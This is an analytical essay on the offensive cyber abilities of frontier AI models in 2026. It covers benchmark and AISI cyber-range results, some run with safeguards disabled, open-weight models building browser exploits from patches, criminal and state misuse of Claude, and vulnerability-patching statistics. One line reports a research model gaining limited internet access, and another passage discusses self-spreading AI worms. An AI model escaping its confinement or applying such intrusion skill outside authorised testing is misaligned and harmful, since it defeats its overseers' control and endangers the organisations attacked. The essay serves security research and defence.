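Anthropic made a much larger claim on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. The model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* says Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old. One of Anthropic's examples was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

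Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of offering the model to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as limiting access to a few major technology companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. This was probably sensible, but it meant few outsiders could test the claim.

The most thorough outside check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence two months later. Epoch AI reached different conclusions about finding flaws and about exploiting them.

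Published flaw counts and company reports suggest that language models are very good at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations published each month and found 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Mozilla rated one model as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

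But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits, so companies were searching much harder. If an older model with the same budget would have found the same flaws, the count jumped because of the extra spending. Epoch AI gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. The start-up AISLE says that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. And in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had reportedly already used.

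I would not lean hard on either.

Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is far easier than finding one in a large project. Curl's maintainers had already fixed the flaws that earlier tools could find, and if few were left, even a much better model would have had little to report. Running old and new models on the same code with the same budget would settle how they compare, but Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

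Mythos Preview has a clearer advantage in separating real flaws from false alarms. Cloudflare and curl's maintainers both noted how few false alarms it raised. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. This saves the people who read the reports a lot of time. However, early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's rival model, still had to direct the models and check their findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

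### From a flaw to a working exploit

The evidence on exploits is stronger. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into an index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead.

One of these benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests an ability the 2016 machines lacked. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with the standard defences switched on. The model receives a description of each flaw and earns credit for up to 16 capabilities, the last of which is running code of the attacker's choice. Mechanical Phish could not plan the steps needed to get past defences like these, even in small programs.

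GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 39 percent on a version of the test that OpenAI built from flaws disclosed in the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws, and public discussions of how to exploit them, may have been in the model's training data. The newer flaws may also be harder. The two scores don't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

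The model's third score was 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 flaws. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 percent of these flaws can be made to run an attacker's code. If OpenAI used the full set with the default settings, the model exploited roughly two-thirds of the exploitable flaws.

While working on the recent flaws, the model found and used two zero-days, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of the protected area where a hardened browser runs websites and took over the host computer. It also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

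These are OpenAI's reports about its own model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, partly confirms them. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because they tested different systems and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

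### Attacks on whole networks

A break-in takes more than an exploit for one program. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well models do the rest using cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which a model must get from first access to a final goal on its own.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI built a route for the attack into the network and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did not finish every attempt, but it completed 22 steps on average. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial controls.

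| Range | Reported | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None, but 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
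| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and press reports on it.

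Zero Energy is a different kind of test because AISI did not build in an attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a simulated research company with separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Each model started on a computer loaded with hacking tools but had no password for the company's systems. Its instructions were to gain administrative control of the research network, with no guidance on how to do it.

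GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) refers to the fastest single run, which cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 rightly objects in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has reported how long human attackers would need to pass it.

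Twelve successes in twelve attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time. Even so, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is striking, because Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's July comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI says Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

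Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on such a network:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit such work.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI treats this as starting with a foothold already inside.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections for passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.
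- The computers had no security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of November.

The setup error most weakens the claim that the models "broke in". They moved through a hardened network and took control of its best-protected part, but the test doesn't establish that they could have entered the network from outside.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. Under OpenAI's published definition, a model qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating.

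AISI also underestimated the speed of the change. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year rather than nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

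### When nobody is watching

None of these ranges had human defenders. In The Last Ones, a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but no security team read or responded to the alerts.

That leaves out much of how real networks survive attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 5 percent chance of noticing each step of an attack, independently of the others. A 32-step attack would then go unnoticed about 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). With a 1 percent chance per step, it would go unnoticed about 72 percent of the time. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer for an AI attacker, or whether a team that noticed the attack would act in time. An alert team would have a fair chance to respond to an attack lasting 15 hours, the median run, but there may be no one on duty if it begins on a Friday night.

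GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51. So a model can get much better at breaking in while barely improving at avoiding detection, at least on these tests. A model might behave more carefully if it were told that alarms matter than it does in a test range where they don't.

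Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. It had no employees to trick and no forgotten old servers, so in some ways a real company might be easier to enter. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. It plans a new version of the range with separate starting points outside and inside the network, which should show how much the setup error helped.

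### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards matter less for open-weight models because anyone can download the models and remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index and estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

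If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, a downloadable model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities would arrive around March or April 2027. AISI warns against assuming the lag will stay the same, because the open models it tested had caught up only with closed models from before the jump in April.

The models also differ in price. A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try 70 times with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run. Repeated tries help if the model failed by bad luck, but not if it can't do one of the steps, and it isn't always clear from AISI's data which was the case.

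Open-weight models can already exploit some well-defended software. Mozilla publishes the source code of a Firefox security fix before the updated browser reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Bao warned of this danger in 2018.

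A fix shows where the flaw is, so GLM-5.3's task was easier than finding a zero-day. Even so, $1,000 for an exploit against a modern browser is far less than the prize money browser exploits earned in 2016.

### What the 2016 machines lacked

The CGC machines followed procedures that people had written in advance, such as Mechanical Phish's fixed list of crash types. Language models, by contrast, can read source code and documentation, so they can often tell what a program is supposed to do. This helps them find flaws that cause no crash, which a fuzzer cannot detect. The FFmpeg example suggests why reading also helps with memory errors. A fuzzer can run a faulty line millions of times without hitting the rare value that triggers the fault, but reading the code can reveal that the value is possible.

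They can also change their approach when something fails. AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, describes the Astra models forming hypotheses about the hardened services, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Mayhem, by contrast, could do nothing about the reversed labels in its traffic records at DEF CON, and Rebert stayed up to fix them.

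The third difference is chaining, which is perhaps the most important for attackers. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview combined minor bugs, each of which a maintainer might reasonably leave unfixed for months, into a serious exploit. In 2016, each target was a separate small program, and one flaw was usually enough.

Fuzzers, debuggers and analysers are still in use, and they are much faster than a language model at running a program a million times. A model can start them, read the results and decide what to try next. In 2016, code that the builders had written months earlier made those decisions.

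Humans still have part of their advantage in one of the strengths on Brumley's list, inventing new kinds of attack. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview found no entirely new classes of flaw. The Astra models' experiments on Zero Energy come closer to invention, but a new way through one network is a smaller advance than a new class of flaw.

### How much the contest contributed

Some of this work builds on the CGC. Shellphish and Trail of Bits went on to compete in AIxCC, and the open-source tools that they and others improved for the 2016 final are still in use. AIxCC in turn influenced Google's Big Sleep, whose researchers chose SQLite as a target partly because Team Atlanta's system had found a less serious bug in it during the AIxCC semifinal.

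The CGC also required machines to prove each flaw to a referee. Big Sleep reproduces the flaws it finds, and Mythos Preview's reports contain few false alarms, partly because of its exploits. Human hackers had used working exploits as proof long before the CGC, but the contest was an early demonstration that machines could do the same.

The case for general progress is stronger, though. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attacking skill increasingly comes from broader improvements in programming and working independently. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's original, more cautious wording, which makes the claim conditional with an "if". It also notes that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had taken part in the CGC, reached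 similar levels within weeks of each other.

Angr and AFL also can't explain how suddenly models improved, because both tools had been free for about a decade by 2026. AISI says that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and that no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks.

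Zero Energy comes closest to a controlled comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked the same network with no human help, and one always failed while the other always succeeded. The obvious explanation is that the successful model was better in general, possibly with extra training on security work.

How much credit the older methods deserve depends on the task. They deserve a large share for finding memory errors in C, since fuzzing alone found most of AIxCC's planted C flaws. The 2016 machines offered almost nothing that helps with planning an exploit against modern defences or moving through an unmapped network. The earlier work may also have helped indirectly, because language models learn from public text, which includes contest write-ups, research papers and the code of tools like angr. Nobody has trained a model without that material to measure how much it helps.

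## Whether fixing kept pace and attacks changed

Walker described a future in which a system on an ordinary company network wrote and installed a patch within 20 seconds of detecting an attack. Nobody keeps records that would show how often that happens. But several organisations count newly reported flaws, released fixes and attacks, and their figures for 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of whether people have fixed flaws as fast as machines now find them.

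Most publicly reported flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international list. VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and attacks, had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase.

The total grew partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks. But that can't explain the increase at Microsoft, which has long numbered its own flaws and whose count rose much faster than the total.

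### Microsoft's thousand fixes a month

Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*), compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged about 100 a month.

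Microsoft now fixes flaws at roughly ten times its old rate. It credits AI with helping to find and fix them, though Krebs doesn't say how many patches a model drafted.

Even that was too slow in the spring. According to a ProPublica story on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page, reporters viewed a recording of a Microsoft meeting in mid-May in which a manager said Claude Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. The monthly totals don't show whether Microsoft has caught up since, because they count only the bugs its engineers have finished fixing.

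Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The number is hard to interpret because an "issue" could be anything from a serious flaw to a careless setting. Still, both companies own their code and employ people to repair it, whereas volunteers maintain most open-source software.

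### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source projects, where somebody else has to write or accept the fix.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| The firms judged real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported after that review | 1,862 |
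| Anthropic reported without it | 3,225 |
| Maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers had fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported. Debian's volunteers had likewise fixed only a small share of the bugs that Mayhem's builders reported.

The press has mostly used a lower number. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings, listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The count comes from Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). Garrity found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between 8 September and 2 November, while the models had produced 11,813 new candidate flaws.

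The ledger probably understates the fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the September ledger had 202 fixes when Anthropic's own total was 421. That total then rose by 208 in two months, not by 15. Garrity had also traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic's findings, twice the number marked as fixed. The ledger may lag because Anthropic's policy was to withhold the details of a flaw for 45 days after a patch came out.

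The 12 percent is also a little unfair to the maintainers, because it mixes old reports with new ones. They had received about 2,300 of the 5,087 reports by early September, so more than half were less than two months old in November. If all 629 fixes were for the older reports, the maintainers had fixed 27 percent of those at most, so fixing is slow but hasn't stalled.

People slow the process at two points. First, someone has to check that a candidate vulnerability is real, and Anthropic said in October that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Then a maintainer has to read the report and produce a fix. Anthropic has since shifted some of the checking to maintainers. Its OSS Scanner examines a project at the maintainers' request and sends them findings that no person has reviewed.

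The results at curl, the data-transfer tool, were poor. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said in November that 19 of 34 reports described no vulnerability, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still pending. These results are not directly comparable with the 94 percent that Anthropic's outside firms judged valid, because the firms count a bug as valid even if the maintainer already knows about it or will never fix it. Curl's many earlier audits probably also raised the share of false alarms.

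Since 26 October, Stenberg has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in curl publicly, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Only serious flaws still go through a private channel. More than 90 percent of recent submissions fell below that level of severity.

Anthropic is also shortening the time it gives maintainers to fix a flaw before publishing it. From January 2027, the deadline will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic now sees this happen more often. The ledger contained two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November, although some of that jump may come from a single clean-up of the list.

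### One flaw on its way to a fix

Attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's software after the vendor had a fix. Companies use the software to control computers remotely, so breaking into it is very useful to an attacker. An AI agent from the firm Hacktron AI found the flaw by itself, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article on a report by Google's threat researchers. BeyondTrust disclosed the flaw in February 2026. Within four days the researchers saw one group of attackers using it, and within seven days they saw five more. The attackers stole data and installed programs that mined cryptocurrency.

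BeyondTrust could update the copies it hosted for customers. Customers who ran the software on their own machines needed a person or an automatic updater to install the fix within those four days.

The steps between finding a flaw and being safe from it now look like this:

| Step | Who usually does it in 2026 | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Machines, increasingly | Very little |
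| Prove that it is real | Machines, with people checking | Too few qualified reviewers |
| Draft a patch | Machines or people | Many machine-written patches pass every test but are wrong |
| Review and accept the patch | People | Maintainers' time |
| Release it | People at the vendor or project | Testing and fixed release dates |
| Install it | The customer's staff, or automatic updates | Testing against other software |
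| Protect a device that can't take updates | Whoever owns it | Somebody has to replace or isolate it |

The figures on drafting patches are the weakest. Anthropic includes a patch or a workaround with its reports where it can, but its totals don't separate fixes that maintainers accepted as written from those they rewrote or wrote themselves. Even if they did, a low acceptance rate could mean only that maintainers had no time to review the patches. Experts did check the AIxCC finalists' patches, which ranged from mostly wrong to entirely correct, depending on the system.

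Organisations have become slower to install fixes. Verizon's 2026 annual study of data breaches covers how quickly they fix flaws that attackers are already using. *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), by Tenable, which contributed data to the study, gives the earlier median time to fix a flaw as 32 days. The new median is 43 days, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. Organisations had completely fixed 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

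Those medians come from a study published in 2026, so most of the data must predate the surge in Microsoft's fixes. The surge is unlikely to have improved the medians, because corporate security teams often test updates before installing them, in case a fix breaks other software, and they now have ten times as many Microsoft fixes to consider.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has responded by ranking flaws more strictly. In a June 2026 directive, it told federal agencies to consider whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control the flaw would give them. In the worst cases, agencies must install the fix within three days and check whether someone has already broken in.

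### Attackers' speed

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) is the usual evidence that attackers have sped up. It reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

Defenders often have no time to spare, even though 80 days is longer than the 43 that organisations take to patch. Of the flaws with a first known attack in the first half of 2026, 23 percent came under attack on or before the day they were published. About 200 of the flaws published in that half-year were attacked within 31 days, compared with 495 newly exploited flaws of all ages.

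The drop to 80 days may also exaggerate the change. The number of published flaws grew by 45 percent in half a year, so the flaws available to attackers were younger on average. That would shorten the median even if attackers worked no faster. The number of flaws attacked within a month, about 200, had barely changed from 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

In individual cases, though, attacks can begin extremely quickly. VulnCheck runs decoys, real installations of vulnerable software that it watches for attacks. On 8 November 2026 it issued CVE numbers for a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began using five of the flaws against the decoys within 24 hours. By 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from only 12 internet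 addresses. Baines doesn't say how many clinics the same attackers reached.

Cornelißen reports that CrowdStrike, another security company, looked at attacks for which someone had published working example code and found that 88 percent began within 48 hours of the code's publication. AI has increased the supply of such code but not its quality. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's reviewers now often see fake exploits written by AI, although they most often reject submissions because they contain no exploit.

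### A constant share of a larger total

VulnCheck finds that attackers use about 1.4 percent of published flaws and that this share has held steady during 2026. If the share stays constant while the number of published flaws doubles from, say, 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to 1,400.

The share was higher before 2026. It was 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and had peaked at 2.7 percent in late 2023. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives the count of 884 exploited flaws for 2025.

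| Period | Published flaws | Newly exploited flaws | Share | Exploited per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% | 74 |
| January to June 2026 | About 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% | 83 |
| 1 January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 | 1,363 | 1.4% | 131 |

The figure of 35,000 is 495 divided by 1.4 percent. On these figures, the monthly number of newly exploited flaws rose by about three-quarters between 2025 and 2026, even though each published flaw became less likely to be attacked.

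Most of that rise would have had to come after June, at more than 190 flaws a month. This may be a real acceleration, or the later figure may include attacks that VulnCheck recorded late or in a different way. Zero Day Clock, which combines VulnCheck's catalogue with several others, lists only 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026. Google's researchers, who use a narrower definition, also see an increase. They counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month.

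Counts of exploited flaws also depend on who is watching. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against its decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of those. By mid-October, CISA had added 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited flaws that year, while Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000. Even if attackers had exploited several times 26, they would have ignored the great majority of the flaws Microsoft fixed.

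Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 percent. For flaws credited to Anthropic, the figure in November was 2 of 442. These numbers are good evidence that AI-found flaws aren't especially attractive to attackers once they have been reported. But they provide almost no information about flaws that attackers find with AI, because attackers don't seek credit for finding them.

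### Attacks run largely by AI

In 2025 Anthropic described two of the clearest cases. In August it reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some over $500,000. Claude looked for weak systems, collected passwords and helped decide which data to take and how much to ask for, but a person directed the operation.

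In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. People also chose the targets and built the software that kept Claude running. Claude made mistakes that a human spy would probably have caught, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Almost all the public evidence for both cases comes from Anthropic, which could see the attackers' conversations with Claude but has a commercial interest in how people view its abilities.

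In February 2026, Amazon described a third case, in which Russian-speaking attackers with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. They relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and tended to move on when a target was well defended.

In all three cases people chose the goal and stayed involved, so none was autonomous in the way the CGC machines were. The AI mainly let a few people do what had previously taken a larger team. Nobody knows how common this is, because victims can usually see that someone broke in but not which tools the attackers used. Baines, for instance, could describe the attack programs used against OpenEMR only as purpose-built "(or AI-built)".

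Google's researchers suggest that attackers may get more from AI by studying published fixes than by searching for zero-days. GLM-5.3's success with Firefox fixes is consistent with this.

### Worms and escaped tools

EFF worried in 2016 about a worm that would discover new zero-days as it spread. Neither Garrity's report on the first half of 2026 nor Greig's article on Google's findings describes one outside a laboratory, though this is weak evidence because neither was a search for worms. A successful worm should also cause a jump in the number of flaws that attackers use before anyone publishes them. VulnCheck's percentages imply a slight fall instead, from about 256 flaws used on or before publication day in 2025, or 128 per half-year, to 116 in the first half of 2026. These figures stop before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

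Ordinary worms are still around. In September 2025, one called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, without using any new software flaws. It stole developers' login credentials and published infected versions of their packages.

A worm that looked for new flaws itself would also need enough computing power to run an AI model. The models that can find and exploit new flaws are far too large to run on a camera or a home router, so the worm would have to call a model on a rented or stolen server, or through an AI company's service. Defenders could try to cut that connection. This obstacle is not permanent, because smaller models keep improving.

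EFF also asked researchers to consider what would happen if one of their tools escaped onto the public internet. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models for part of September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

### Whether defenders or attackers gained

Garrity thinks that, for now, giving frontier models to defenders is more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Some evidence supports him. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has fallen, there has been no flood of new zero-days, and Microsoft's engineers have closed more than 5,000 holes that attackers could otherwise have found. Garrity's company sells information about which flaws deserve attention, so it benefits if customers believe that most can wait, but it publishes enough of its figures for others to check his argument.

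The argument that attackers benefit more rests on the same surge in patches. If vendors release ten times as many patches while customers take longer to install them, attackers have far more known flaws to choose from. In Verizon's study, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of breaches, more than by any other route.

That trend began before the strongest models arrived. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. AI may have contributed, but so did the growing number of companies watching for attacks. In Garrity's data, one-third of the newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were in website-management software, mostly WordPress add-ons, and part of the longer-term increase occurred because companies had begun to catalogue those add-ons more thoroughly.

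Both arguments are probably right, but about different systems. Defenders have most likely gained where the company that writes the software can also update it, as with a browser or a hosted service. Attackers have most likely gained against software that each customer has to patch, because they can now do more during the delay between a fix's release and its installation. Schneier thought connected devices with no way to receive patches would suffer most in the early years. Firewalls, routers and similar equipment remain among attackers' favourite targets, and Google's researchers attributed 14 percent of the flaws exploited between January and August 2026 to edge and security devices. CISA issued a separate directive that year on edge devices that their makers no longer support, which may never receive patches.
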